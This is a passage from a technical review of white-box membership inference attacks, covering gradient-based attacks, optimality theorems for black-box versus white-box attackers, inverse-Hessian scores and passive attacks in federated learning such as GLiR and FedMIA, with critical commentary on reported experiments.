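| ResNet-18 | 99.8% / 89.5% | 1.3% | 1.0% | 96.9% / 59.9% | 1.7% | 1.9% |

The gains on the first two networks are very large and persist at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, where LeakBoost found 1.4% to 3.4% of members. The other two networks show little or no gain.

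This pattern is strange because models that overfit more usually leak more. LeakBoost reaches an AUC of 0.81 on the CIFAR-10 transformer, which has a generalisation gap of under 5 points and doesn't come close to fitting its training data, but only 0.53 on the ResNet, which fits its training data almost perfectly. Kravchik Taub and colleagues suggest that transformers and shallow networks leak more when an attacker probes them, but they don't explain why. A result this unusual needs independent replication.

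The attacker also gets more information than the basic method requires. For each target, Kravchik Taub and colleagues used 2,000 known members and 2,000 known non-members to choose among 72 combinations of settings. They ran no black-box attack for comparison, and their white-box baselines perform close to guessing. In the ImpMIA experiments, the likelihood ratio attack identified 5.3% of members on a similarly trained CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, at a false-positive rate 100 times lower.

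### Diffusion and language models

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise. During training, the developer adds random noise ε to an image, with more noise at later timesteps t, and the network learns to predict ε from the noisy image x_t. The loss is the squared error of the prediction, ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖², where θ stands for the parameters. Earlier white-box attacks on diffusion models mostly compared this loss to a threshold. This works better at some timesteps than at others, so the attacker had to search for good ones.

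Pang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *White-box Membership Inference Attacks against Diffusion Models*, use the gradient instead:

∂L/∂θ = 2(ε_θ(x_t, t) − ε)ᵀ ∂ε_θ/∂θ

As in a classifier, the gradient is the prediction error multiplied by the sensitivity of the output to the parameters, so two images with the same loss can have different gradients. The full gradient has millions of entries at every timestep, so the attacker samples and aggregates it, then trains an attack model on the result. The attacker gets labelled examples by training shadow models, though Pang and colleagues aim to use fewer than the 16 in an earlier likelihood ratio attack on diffusion models.

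They report success rates close to 100% and AUCs near 1.0 against models trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and against Imagen, a text-to-image model, trained on a set of captioned photographs. In one use they describe, an artist downloads a public model to check whether its developer trained it on the artist's work.

These results are much stronger than those gradients give on classifiers, but they don't show how much of the improvement comes from using gradients. An attack model that learns from many features has an advantage over a threshold on one loss, whatever the features are. An equal comparison would train the same kind of attack model on the diffusion model's separate losses at every timestep. The argument that gradients must be better because they have more dimensions is a plausibility argument, which Nasr and colleagues also made for classifiers.

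Most of these methods are harder to apply to large language models. For a model with 7 billion parameters, storing one gradient for each of 80,000 candidates would take about 1.1 petabytes at two bytes per entry, although an attacker could work through the parameters in blocks. The theory behind ImpMIA also assumes that the network fits every training record, but developers often pre-train language models with only one pass over most of the text.

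Fine-tuned language models should suit these attacks better because the private dataset is smaller, training may repeat it several times, and the starting weights are often public. If Cretu and colleagues' finding about starting weights extends from their small classifiers to language models, shadow models fine-tuned from the same public weights would be aligned with the target without any reordering.

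## Whether parameters can reveal more than the loss

White-box attacks have often gained little over good black-box ones, and a theorem offers one explanation. In *White-box vs Black-box*, Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues prove that if training is random in a particular way, the best possible membership attack needs only the target model's loss. Suri and colleagues replied in 2024 that ordinary training is not random in that way, and that the best attack needs the parameters too.

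### The black-box optimality theorem

The theorem has three premises.

1. Training is random. For example, batches come in random order, so the same training set can produce many different parameter vectors W, each with some probability.
2. Every candidate record is a member with the same probability, independently of the others.
3. The probability of ending up with W is proportional to exp(−(total loss of W on the members) / T).

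The argument depends mostly on the third premise, that parameters with a lower training loss are more probable. A number T, called the temperature, controls how much more probable they are. As T approaches zero, training always finds the lowest loss. At T = 1, training amounts to Bayesian inference, which draws parameters in proportion to how well they explain the data.

Now take one record z, on which the model has loss ℓ(W, z), and suppose that the attacker knows all the other members. Let Q(W) be the probability of W when the owner trains on those others alone. Adding z to the training set adds ℓ(W, z) to the total loss, which multiplies the probability of W by exp(−ℓ(W, z)/T). The new probabilities must still sum to one, so this factor has to be divided by its average over models drawn from Q. The likelihood ratio is therefore

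P(W if z is a member) / P(W if it is not) = exp(−ℓ(W, z)/T) / (average of exp(−ℓ/T) over Q)

and its logarithm is the optimal score:

score = (τ(z) − ℓ(W, z)) / T, where τ(z) = −T ln(average of exp(−ℓ/T) over Q)

Sablayrolles and colleagues describe τ(z) as the typical loss of the record under models that were not trained on it. τ(z) is a soft minimum, so it gives more weight to the models with lower loss on the record.

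Suppose half the models trained without z have a loss of 0.5 on it and half have a loss of 2. At T = 1, the typical loss is 0.99. If the target model's loss is 0.1, the score is 0.89, which multiplies the odds of membership by 2.4. At T = 0.1, the same loss multiplies the odds by about 109, because training is less random and a low loss is less likely to occur by chance. If the typical loss were also 0.1, the score would be zero and the attacker's odds would not change.

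Black-box access is enough because Q(W) cancels. Q(W) is the only part of either probability that depends on anything about W besides the loss on z, and it is the same whether or not z is a member. An attacker who doesn't know the other members has to average over the possible training sets, giving more weight to those that fit W better. Under the third premise, these weights depend on W only through its losses on the other records, which a black-box attacker can also get by querying the model.

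The attacker needs the model's loss, not just its predicted label, and enough knowledge of the data and training procedure to work out the typical loss.

### Why the typical loss is costly

No one can compute the average over Q exactly for a neural network, so the attacker has to train models without the record and measure their losses. In principle, the attacker needs a separate set of models for each combination of record and guess about the other members. Lassila, Östman and colleagues count N × M × K models for N records, M guesses and K models per guess in *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025). With 1,000 records, 10 guesses per record and 64 models per guess, that would be 640,000 models.

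Practical attacks reuse one set of shadow models for every record. Lassila and colleagues derive such an attack, called BASE, from the theorem and report that it matches or beats the likelihood ratio attack with much less computation. They also show that BASE ranks records in the same way as a particular setting of RMIA, a recent attack that compares the record with random other records. So the 2019 theory also helps to explain RMIA, a strong attack whose inventors derived it differently.

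Lassila and colleagues extend the theorem to models that make predictions about linked records, such as people in a social network. Adding a person to the training set of such a model also changes its losses on that person's neighbours, and the optimal score includes these changes. The attacker therefore needs more than the loss on the record itself, but can still work from the model's outputs alone.

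Sablayrolles and colleagues tried two simpler versions on a small CIFAR-10 network. A fixed threshold on the loss, which assumes the typical loss is the same for every image, was right 77.1% of the time. A separate threshold for each image, set using 30 shadow models, was right 77.6% of the time. They concluded that calibrating the threshold to each image matters little on such images and used the fixed threshold for their larger experiments. In hindsight this looks like a mistake, because calibration helps most at low false-positive rates and they measured only average performance.

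### A model that estimates a mean

Calibration matters much more in the simplest example that Sablayrolles and colleagues give. The records are points in d dimensions, scattered around a true mean μ with a variance of 1 in every direction. The model is just the average of the n members, and its loss on a point z is half the squared distance, ½‖z − W‖². Apart from a constant, the typical loss is

τ(z) = n / (2(n + 1)) × ‖z − μ‖²

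A point far from μ has a high loss whether or not it is a member. Each member pulls the average towards itself, which slightly lowers its own loss.

With 100 members and 2,000 dimensions, the loss averages 990 for members and 1,010 for non-members. But some points are further from μ than others, and this alone gives the losses a standard deviation of about 32. The best fixed threshold is therefore right only about 62% of the time. Subtracting the typical loss removes almost all of this variation and leaves a standard deviation of about 4.5, so the calibrated attack is right about 99% of the time. Both attacks use only the loss on the record, but the calibrated attack also requires μ or an estimate of it from other data.

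### The gradient score that beat a fixed threshold

One experiment in the same paper seems to contradict its theorem. Sablayrolles and colleagues derived a white-box score that compares the target's parameters W with the parameters W₀ of a reference model trained without the record:

score = −(W − W₀) · ∇ℓ(W₀, z)

Training on z moves the parameters in the direction opposite to the gradient ∇ℓ(W₀, z), so the score is high if the target model differs from the reference model in that direction.

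They tested it on a logistic regression (a one-layer classifier) that separates trucks from boats using image features from a network trained on CIFAR-100. With 400 images, the gradient score was right 57.0% of the time, the fixed loss threshold 54.4%, and the gap attack 52.1%. With 6,000 images, the figures were 51.8%, 51.0% and 50.7%.

The theorem says that no white-box attack can beat the calibrated loss, but a fixed threshold is not calibrated. The gradient score is. For a small difference between the two models, the change in loss is roughly the gradient times the change in parameters, so

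−(W − W₀) · ∇ℓ(W₀, z) ≈ ℓ(W₀, z) − ℓ(W, z)

The right-hand side is the reference model's loss minus the target's loss. An attacker with the same reference model could compute it from the two models' outputs. For the model that estimates a mean, the two sides differ by the same amount for every record, so they rank the records identically. The 2.6-point gain is therefore more likely to come from the reference model than from the parameters, although Sablayrolles and colleagues did not run the black-box version on this classifier.

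They could not use the gradient score on neural networks, because the hidden units of separately trained networks do not line up.

### Why ordinary training breaks the third premise

Suri and colleagues accept the use of Bayes' rule but dispute the third premise, which describes a special training method called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. This method adds random noise of equal strength in every direction and shrinks the learning rate towards zero. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent takes discrete steps with a learning rate that does not vanish, and its noise is structured because it comes from the choice of batch.

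Near a minimum, the batch noise tends to be stronger in directions where the loss curves steeply. The pull back towards the minimum is also stronger there, so the two effects roughly cancel. With a small learning rate, the parameters therefore end up spread about equally in all directions around the minimum. The probability of reaching particular parameters depends mainly on their distance from the minimum, not on their loss.

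For example, suppose the loss has a curvature of 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another. Moving 0.1 from the minimum in the steep direction raises the loss by 0.05, and so does moving 1 in the flat direction. Under the third premise, the two positions are equally probable. Under stochastic gradient descent, the position in the flat direction is much less probable because it is ten times as far from the minimum. An attacker who sees only the loss can't distinguish the two positions.

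### The inverse-Hessian score

Suri and colleagues derive a new optimal score from this distribution. Let W₀* be the minimum of the training loss without z, and W₁* the minimum with it. The main part of the score compares how close W is to each.

The attacker finds the distances with the Hessian H of the training loss. Near a minimum, the gradient equals H times the displacement from the minimum, so multiplying the gradient by the inverse matrix H⁻¹ recovers the displacement. This gives two vectors:

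- a = H⁻¹∇L₀(W), the displacement of W from W₀*, where ∇L₀ is the average gradient over the other members
- b = H⁻¹g, where g is the gradient on z, so that adding z to n training records moves the minimum by −b/n

The difference between the squared distances is then

‖W − W₁*‖² − ‖W − W₀*‖² = (1/n) × (I₁ + I₂), with I₁ = ‖b‖²/n and I₂ = 2a · b

I₁ measures how far the record can move the minimum. I₂ measures whether W has moved from W₀* in the direction that the record would push it, in which case I₂ is negative. Without weight decay, and with learning rate η and momentum β (a setting that carries part of each step over to the next), the full score is

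score = ℓ(W, z) / (1 + β) − (I₁ + I₂) / η

Weight decay adds two further terms, which are negligible in practice.

Suppose the minimum is at (0, 0) without the record and at (0.2, 0) with it, and the target's parameters are (0.15, 0.3). The squared distance is 0.1125 from the first point and 0.0925 from the second, so the evidence favours membership. The large displacement in the second direction doesn't affect the comparison, because the record doesn't move the minimum in that direction.

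The two terms are most useful together. If training reaches an exact minimum, a member's gradient balances the gradients of all the other members, which makes I₁ + I₂ equal to −‖b‖²/n. For a non-member, the members' gradients balance without it, and the sum is +‖b‖²/n. On a classifier of shopping records, the AUC was .591 with I₁ alone, .704 with I₂ alone, and .779 with both. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, attacks using I₁ identified 0.1% of members, those using I₂ identified 0.7%, and those using both identified 16.7%. Self-influence is closely related to I₁, which may partly explain why it also does poorly at low false-positive rates.

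Oddly, the loss has a positive sign in the score, so on its own this term would count a high loss as evidence of membership. Suri and colleagues argue that the other terms grow with the loss and outweigh it, so the score as a whole is still higher for records with a low loss. They admit this step is not rigorous.

### Testing the inverse-Hessian attack

The theoretical score averages over everything the attacker does not know about the other records. The inverse-Hessian attack avoids this averaging by assuming the attacker knows every other member. Suri and colleagues therefore present it as a tool for auditors rather than a realistic threat. It needs no shadow models, but it needs the learning rate, momentum and weight decay.

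They compared it with the likelihood ratio attack, which had 127 shadow models for each target.

| Dataset | Target model | AUC, loss threshold | AUC, likelihood ratio | AUC, inverse-Hessian | Members found at 0.1% false positives (likelihood ratio / inverse-Hessian) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purchase-100 | One hidden layer of 32 units | .531 | .644 | .703 | 0.98% / 7.52% |
| MNIST-Odd (is a digit odd or even?) | Logistic regression | .500 | .568 | .542 | 0.63% / 0.51% |
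| FashionMNIST (clothing images) | One hidden layer of 6 units | .507 | .578 | .594 | 0.63% / 0.89% |

The white-box attack is clearly better on Purchase-100. An appendix gives the likelihood ratio attack's AUC on that dataset as .634, which would make the gap slightly larger. On FashionMNIST, the difference of .016 is smaller than the reported spread of about .02 in each result. The white-box attack's worse result on MNIST-Odd is harder to explain. Suri and colleagues chose a squared-error loss for that model because it should fit their theory especially well, so an optimal attack should have done better.

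The attacks also find different members. In a test on 500 members, with a false-positive rate of 30%, each attack found about 65% of them, but their results matched for only 44% of the 500. If the results were independent, they would match for 54%. The lower agreement suggests that the parameters contain some information that the likelihood ratio attack misses. At a false-positive rate of 5%, however, the results matched somewhat more often than independent results would.

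The target models are tiny. The Purchase-100 network has about 22,000 weights, so its Hessian has about 500 million entries and takes up roughly 4 gigabytes. Preparing the attack took 43 minutes, while training the shadow models took 192 minutes. An approximate version avoids storing the Hessian and is almost as accurate, but it takes 85 seconds per record, or nearly a day for 1,000 records.

The attack also did less well on a slightly larger network. On a four-layer classifier trained on 25,000 shopping records, its AUC was .691, against .843 for the likelihood ratio attack. Part of the problem was damping, a constant that the attacker adds to the Hessian's eigenvalues so that the matrix can be inverted. Raising it from 0.2 to 0.5 increased the AUC to .768. With this setting, the attack found 12.1% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, while the likelihood ratio attack found 9.1%.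 At a rate of 1%, however, it found only 13.1%, while the likelihood ratio attack found 25.2%. Suri and colleagues have no rule for choosing the constant before seeing the results.

### Is the advantage due to the parameters?

An attacker who knows every other member has a large advantage even without the parameters. To measure what the parameters add, Suri and colleagues gave black-box attackers the same knowledge. For each of 1,000 records, they trained 100 models on all the other members and checked whether the target's loss on the record was unusually low compared with theirs. Against two-layer Purchase-100 networks trained on 25,000 records, this attack had an AUC of .737 and the inverse-Hessian attack had .791. Suri and colleagues conclude that the inverse-Hessian attack's advantage comes mainly from the parameters.

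The control is weaker than it looks, because the ordinary likelihood ratio attack had an AUC of .767 without knowing the other members. Extra knowledge can't hurt an attacker who uses it well, so .737 is not the best a black-box attacker can do with it. A version of the likelihood ratio attack with the extra knowledge did even worse, at .633, but it used only models trained without the record. Suri and colleagues did not run the obvious stronger control, which is to train models on the same known members both with and without the record.

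At a false-positive rate of 5%, the attacks found almost the same share of members: 23.0% for the inverse-Hessian attack, 23.4% for the black-box attack with the extra knowledge, and 22.0% for the ordinary likelihood ratio attack. The inverse-Hessian attack's lead is largest at a rate of 0.1%, where it found 19% of members on this target and the likelihood ratio attack found 3%. The control had only 500 non-members, too few to measure a rate that low, so the extra knowledge is hardest to rule out as the explanation for this lead.

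The extra knowledge is necessary. The table gives results for an attacker who knows only some of the other members and estimates the average gradient from those.

| Share of other members known | AUC | Members found at 0.1% false positives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | .791 | 19.1% |
| 90% | .733 | 4.2% |
| 80% | .692 | 1.6% |
| 60% | .638 | 0.9% |
| 20% | .577 | 0.1% |

On the same target, the likelihood ratio attack had an AUC of .743 and found 2.8% of members, while a plain loss threshold had an AUC of .589. The likelihood ratio attack is therefore the better choice for an attacker who knows 80% of the training set, but at 20% the loss alone works better. I₂ depends on a small imbalance between one record's gradient and all the others, so even a few missing records can hide it.

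### Tests on fine-tuned models

Bai, Pradhan and colleagues (2025) tested the attack independently in *Empirical Comparison of Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Transfer Learning*. They took a large vision transformer trained on ImageNet, froze it, and trained only a new last layer on another dataset. This should suit the theory, because the trained part is a single layer and the Hessian is small. The table gives the median share of members found at a false-positive rate of 1%.

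| Fine-tuning data | Images per class | Likelihood ratio | Inverse-Hessian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 12% | 2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,048 | 4% | 2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 128 | 31% | 5% |
| PatchCamelyon (tissue images) | 256 | 10% | 3% |
| PatchCamelyon | 16,384 | 1% | 5% |
| PatchCamelyon | 65,536 | 1% | 4% |

The likelihood ratio attack performs clearly better on small training sets, which are the most vulnerable. As the training set grows, each image has less effect on the outputs, and the attack becomes no better than guessing. The inverse-Hessian attack still finds a few members of the largest PatchCamelyon sets, but its results vary a lot. At 16,384 images per class, the middle half of the ten runs spanned 6 percentage points around a median of 5%.

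Bai and colleagues attribute this exception to the attacker's knowledge of all the other records. They did not test a black-box attack with that knowledge, so we can't tell from the result how much the parameters contribute. The result still shows that an owner who audits a model only with the likelihood ratio attack could miss some leakage.

### What each theorem assumes

| | Black-box optimality theorem | Inverse-Hessian theorem |
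| --- | --- | --- |
| Distribution of the parameters | Proportional to exp(−total loss / T) | Normal, centred on a minimum, with a spread set by batch noise |
| Shape of the loss | Any | Quadratic near the minimum |
| End of training | The distribution above holds, however training reaches it | Training has run long enough for the spread to settle |
| Individual records | No restriction | All have a loss close to the average |
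| Effect of removing one record | No restriction | The Hessian and the lowest loss stay the same |

The second theorem describes the noise of ordinary training more accurately, but it needs more assumptions, and some of them fail for the models and records that matter most. If the lowest training loss is zero, the predicted spread is also zero and the formula no longer works. Large networks often come close to zero training loss. Records also differ widely in their losses, which is why calibration helps. Suri and colleagues expect the last assumption to fail for outliers, which tend to be the easiest members to find.

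Neither theorem covers the way developers usually train large networks, with data augmentation, a learning rate that falls during training, and a stopping point chosen for test accuracy. A large network also has many separate minima, and which one it reaches depends on its starting weights.

The second theorem shows only that the loss on the record is not sufficient. It is usually summarized as showing that black-box access is not sufficient, but a black-box attacker can also query other inputs, and for a simple model the outputs can reveal every parameter. The MNIST-Odd classifier has 784 weights and perhaps a constant, so an attacker who sees its exact outputs on 785 suitable inputs can solve for all of them and then run any white-box attack. Recovering the parameters of a large network takes far more computation, so the distinction between outputs and parameters matters more there, even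 though the outputs may still contain enough information to determine the parameters.

Suri and colleagues say they do not know how much better the best white-box attack is than the best black-box one. The theory behind *ImpMIA* gives another reason to think that parameters can reveal more than the loss, and it applies to networks that fit every training record, where the inverse-Hessian theorem does not hold. But ImpMIA works best when the attacker holds most of the training set, and the inverse-Hessian attack depends even more on having the other members. Any current evidence of a large white-box advantage therefore applies mostly to auditors who already have the data.

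Both theorems concern an attacker who sees only the finished model and has to reason about where training might have ended. An attacker who sees the parameters before and after a single step can test directly whether a record's gradient contributed to that step. *Sequential Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) derives a likelihood ratio for this case.

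## Passive attacks in federated learning

In federated learning, the server and the participants get a new set of model parameters every round, whereas someone who downloads a finished model has only one set. Each participant also keeps training on the same records. A passive attacker can follow how the model's loss or gradient on a record changes over the rounds. It can also subtract one round's parameters from the next round's and check whether the difference contains the record's gradient. The survey *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2024) makes a similar distinction between trend-based and update-based attacks.

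The server is better placed than a participant for both purposes. It receives each participant's parameters right after local training, when they fit that participant's data best. A participant receives only the average of all the uploads, and subtracting its own doesn't let it separate the others unless there are only two participants. Each then has the same information about the other as the server does.

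### The original experiments

Nasr and colleagues attacked federations of four participants, which uploaded their parameters after every epoch. The attacker was either the server, which attacked each participant separately, or a participant, which tried to find out whether a record was in the training data of any of the other three. The attacker observed epochs 100, 150, 200, 250 and 300 for the CIFAR-100 models, and epochs 40, 60, 80, 90 and 100 for the others. It knew half of the target's training records and trained the attack model on them.

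| Target model | Records per participant | Server | Participant | Standalone model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 30,000 | 85.1% | 73.1% | 75.1% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 30,000 | 79.2% | 72.2% | 74.3% |
| Texas hospital data | 8,000 | 66.4% | 62.4% | 68.3% |
| Purchase100 | 10,000 | 72.4% | 65.8% | 73.4% |

The last column repeats the white-box results on finished models for comparison. The server does 10 and 5 points better on the CIFAR-100 models, but slightly worse on the other two. This is a little surprising, because the participants have fewer records than the owners of the standalone models, which should make them easier targets. Nasr and colleagues attribute this to averaging, which reduces each participant's influence on the model.

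The paper includes no black-box attack on the federated models. It also doesn't report their training and test accuracies, so we can't calculate the gap attack's accuracy. We can therefore learn little from the results about how much gradients help in this setting.

Another problem with the CIFAR-100 figures is that the dataset has only 60,000 images, so four participants with 30,000 each must share many of them. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge this overlap for the attack by a participant, but say that the datasets did not overlap in any other experiment. That can't be true of the server's attack if the sizes they list are right.

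If each participant drew its images at random from the 50,000 standard training images, a typical member would be in about two of the other three participants' datasets, and the attacking participant would have 60% of those members in its own. The attack would probably be harder if the datasets didn't overlap.

On the AlexNet, the server's accuracy depended heavily on when it looked.

| Epochs observed | Server's accuracy |
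| --- | --- |
| Every 5th, from 5 to 25 | 57.4% |
| Every 10th, from 10 to 50 | 76.5% |
| Every 50th, from 50 to 250 | 79.5% |
| Every 50th, from 100 to 300 | 85.1% |

Nasr and colleagues suggest that the model learns general features in early epochs and outliers in later ones. They also call repeated updates on the same data a key factor in the attack's accuracy, but this table can't be used to test that because every row has five observations. The last two rows differ only in one epoch, and replacing epoch 50 with epoch 300 added 5.6 points. Much of the 85.1% may come from seeing one late model, and an attack on epoch 300 alone would have shown how much.

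### How averaging dilutes a record

Suppose a participant takes one gradient step on n records, so that its upload reveals the average of n per-record gradients. Treat the gradients of the other records as random draws with mean μ and covariance Σ. Without the target record, the average has mean μ and covariance Σ/n. With it, one of the n gradients is the target's own gradient g, and the mean becomes

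((n − 1)μ + g) / n = μ + (g − μ)/n

The covariance shrinks very slightly, to (n − 1)Σ/n². The record moves the average by (g − μ)/n, and the attacker has to detect this shift against the random variation from the other records.

For a model with one parameter, the average has a standard deviation of σ/√n. The shift, in standard deviations, is |g − μ|/n divided by σ/√n, or |g − μ|/(σ√n). With many parameters, the attacker should give more weight to directions in which gradients vary little. The best weighting gives

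separation = D/√n, where D² = (g − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (g − μ)

D is the Mahalanobis distance, which is the target gradient's distance from the mean in standard deviations. If the attacker sees only the average of four equal participants' uploads, that average covers 4n records and the separation is D/√(4n), half of what it would be for one participant's upload. An attacker who is a participant can subtract its own upload, which leaves 3n records and raises the separation to 58% of the single-upload value.

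If the averages follow normal distributions, the best possible balanced accuracy is Φ(separation/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table gives values for n = 10,000 and D = 200.

| What the attacker sees | Separation | Balanced accuracy | Members found at 0.1% false positives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The target's own upload | 2 | 84% | 14% |
| Average of three participants | 1.15 | 72% | 2.6% |
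| Average of four participants | 1 | 69% | 1.8% |

Dilution costs 15 points of accuracy in this example, but it removes nearly nine tenths of the detections at a low false-positive rate.

Nasr and colleagues varied the number of participants in the AlexNet federation, with one participant as the attacker. The last column shows the results expected for the other participant counts if dilution were the only effect, calculated from their result for two participants.

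| Participants | Reported accuracy | Predicted accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 89.0% | 89.0% |
| 3 | 78.1% | 80.7% |
| 4 | 76.7% (73.1% in the main results) | 76.1% |
| 5 | 67.2% | 73.0% |

The paper does not explain why its two figures for four participants differ. The main results also give 76.7% for an active attack on the DenseNet, so one of the two entries may be a copying mistake.

The accuracy with five participants is lower than dilution predicts. A likely reason is that more participants bring more data, so the shared model overfits less. The agreement for three and four participants is only a rough check, because the Nasr attack differs from the test in the derivation. The attack computes the record's gradient and loss on each observed model, but doesn't compute the difference between two consecutive models.

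### Likelihood-ratio tests on updates

Leemann, Pawelczyk and Kasneci (2023), in *Gaussian Membership Inference Privacy*, derive the best test for an attacker who sees the average gradient. For one training step without added noise, and with many records and parameters, they get a separation of

(d + (2n − 1)K) / (n√(2d + 4nK))

where d is the number of parameters and K is D². In a typical case, each parameter contributes about 1 to K, so K is about d. The formula then gives almost exactly D/√n, or √(d/n). For the example above, with K = d = 40,000, it gives 2.00, and quadrupling n halves it. Records are therefore easiest to detect when the model has many parameters for each record in the average.

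Their attack, GLiR, works as follows.

1. The attacker computes the gradients of other records from the same distribution on the current model, and estimates μ and Σ from them.
2. It computes the target record's gradient.
3. It measures how far the observed average is from the target's gradient, using Σ⁻¹ as the weighting.
4. It converts this distance into a p-value, the probability of a distance at least that small if the record is a non-member. With several steps, it adds up the logarithms.

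The attack needs no shadow models or known members, but it requires inverting a d × d matrix, so Leemann and colleagues tested it on models with only 650 to 2,580 trainable parameters. On simulated gradients with a known distribution, its success matched the theory. On real gradients, where the attacker has to estimate μ and Σ, it did worse but still beat loss-based attacks, including the likelihood ratio attack of Carlini and colleagues. However, those attacks do not use the average gradient.

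Observing five steps instead of one helped a little on CIFAR-10 and hardly at all on the other two datasets. Five independent observations would have multiplied the separation by √5, or about 2.2, but Leemann and colleagues explain that successive updates are not independent and change the model too little. The same can happen in federated learning, because a participant's other records are the same every round, so the variation they cause partly repeats instead of averaging out.

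*Sequential Membership Inference Attacks* covers a case where training has T phases with n new records each, and the attacker knows the only phase in which the target record can appear. If the model just computes a mean, the attacker can calculate that phase's average exactly from the outputs before and after it. The separation is then D/√n, however many phases follow. An attacker with only the final output has to find the record among nT others, so the separation is D/√(nT). With n = 10, D = 5 and T = 10, the separations are 1.6 and 0.5.

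The result fails if the record stays in the training data for later phases, so it fits a phone that takes part in one round better than a hospital that takes part in all of them. The same paper also tests the idea on a small classifier of clothing images. A score based on the change in parameters between two models detected the target record better than the change in the record's loss did, so the white-box attacker had an advantage over a black-box attacker with access at the same moments in training. But the target was an outlier, the record with the most unusual gradient among 1,000 candidates.

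### Nearly perpendicular gradients

Inverting the covariance matrix of a network with millions of parameters is infeasible, but Li, Li and Ribeiro (2023) found a way around this in *Effective Passive Membership Inference Attacks in Federated Learning Against Overparameterized Models*. They observed that, near parameters that generalise well, the gradients of large image classifiers behave like independent random vectors with no preferred direction, which are nearly perpendicular in high dimensions. *One-shot Empirical Privacy Estimation* (2023) uses the same fact to test whether an artificial participant took part in training.

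The attacker can then simply compute the cosine of the angle between the update and the target's gradient. If n perpendicular gradients all have length ℓ, their average has length ℓ/√n, and its inner product with any one of them is ℓ²/n. The cosine for a member is therefore

(ℓ²/n) / (ℓ × ℓ/√n) = 1/√n

For a non-member, the cosine varies around 0 with a standard deviation of about 1/√d. Dividing a member's mean cosine, about 1/√n, by this standard deviation gives √(d/n), the same separation as before.

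For a ResNet-18 with 11 million parameters and a participant with 5,000 images, the cosine would be 0.014 for members and typically within 0.0003 of zero for non-members. That is a difference of 47 standard deviations, so an attack would identify every member. Real attacks miss some members, so real gradients must be far from this ideal. Images of the same class probably have similar gradients, and a participant usually takes many training steps before uploading.

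Li and colleagues built one attack on the cosine and another on gradient differences. Neither needs private data. When they made a network more overparameterised without changing its architecture, the attacks tended to get stronger, as expected from √(d/n).

### Comparing participants with each other

The likelihood ratio attack needs shadow models to show how a model behaves when trained without the target record. *FedMIA* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that a federated server already has such models in the participants' uploads. If the participants' datasets don't overlap, at most one of them contains the record, so all the other uploads show how a model behaves without it.

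1. In each round, the server computes a score for the record on every upload. The score is either the uploaded model's loss on the record or the cosine between the update and the record's gradient.
2. It fits a normal distribution to the scores of all participants except the target, after discarding any score more than three standard deviations above their mean.
3. It computes the probability that this distribution would produce a less member-like score than the target's.
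4. It averages the probabilities over all rounds and compares the result with a threshold.

If the other participants' cosines average 0.002 with a standard deviation of 0.002, and the target's is 0.006, the probability for that round is 97.7%.

The rule for discarding scores is meant to remove other participants that have the record. It can never do so with ten participants, the usual number in these experiments, because none of the other nine scores can be more than 2.83 standard deviations above their mean, which is below the rule's cutoff. This probably does no harm, because if another participant has the record, the target does not, and the other participant's high score makes the target look even less like an owner.

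The table gives the share of members that each attack found at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The results for the classifiers are after 300 rounds. DermNet is a set of photographs of skin diseases. The loss series attack tracks the model's confidence over the rounds, and the averaged cosine attack applies Li and colleagues' attack over many rounds.

| Target model | Loss | Loss series | Cosine | Averaged cosine | FedMIA with loss | FedMIA with cosine |
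| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.2% | 25.3% | 7.3% | 54.7% | 53.8% | 67.0% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 0.4% | 16.8% | 5.5% | 44.0% | 57.4% | 68.7% |
| AlexNet, DermNet | 0.3% | 22.8% | 9.5% | 41.0% | 48.2% | 62.3% |
| ResNet-18, DermNet | 0.3% | 32.2% | 0.7% | 19.9% | 35.6% | 31.8% |
| Diffusion model, Tiny-ImageNet | 1.1% | 1.5% | 2.4% | 1.8% | 3.2% | 4.5% |

The two versions of FedMIA differ only in their score, which is the loss in one and a gradient-based cosine in the other, so they allow a fair comparison of outputs and gradients. The cosine version finds 11 to 14 percentage points more members on the first three models and 4 points fewer on the fourth. These results are some of the best evidence that gradients help at low false-positive rates. The AUC alone would not show this gain on the first model, where it is 0.90 with the loss and 0.89 with the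 cosine.

Most of the improvement over a plain loss threshold comes from comparing losses across rounds and participants, not from gradients. This comparison raises the first row from 0.2% to 53.8%. Averaging the cosine over rounds also helps a lot, whereas Leemann and colleagues gained little from five steps, probably because 300 rounds cover all of training and give the gradients time to change. *United We Defend* (2026) likewise reports that attacks which follow a record over time outperform those based on updates, although FedMIA with the cosine follows records over time and also uses updates.

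The plain loss attack probably looks worse here than it should. Most of the non-members in these tests are other participants' training records, which the shared model has also learned to fit. The loss can therefore show that a record was in some participant's training data, but it can't identify the participant.

The ResNet-18 results on DermNet are also odd. An attack that finds 32% of members with almost no false positives and ranks the rest at random has an AUC of about 0.66. Zhu and colleagues report 0.52 for the loss series, which would mean it ranks the remaining members well below non-members.

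FedMIA got stronger as the number of participants grew, whereas an attack by a participant gets weaker. The server still receives the target's own upload and has more uploads to compare with it. More local epochs per round also strengthened FedMIA. The attack did not always improve in later rounds, and its success fell by about 5 points towards the end of training.

When Zhu and colleagues gave each participant images from only a few classes, FedMIA found more than 98% of members. The loss series attack found 95% or more, so this setting is easy for almost any attack. As they point out, the label alone can reveal which participant has an image. This test breaks the membership game's condition that members and non-members come from the same distribution, so the 98% is weak evidence of memorisation.

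FedMIA only works if the server can read individual uploads, which secure aggregation prevents.

### Last-layer gradient norms over time

*An Efficient Gradient-Based Inference Attack for Federated Learning* (Montaña-Fernández and Ortega-Fernandez, 2025) reduces each round to a single number, the norm of the last layer's gradient on the record. After 10 rounds, a record has 10 numbers, which a logistic regression classifies.

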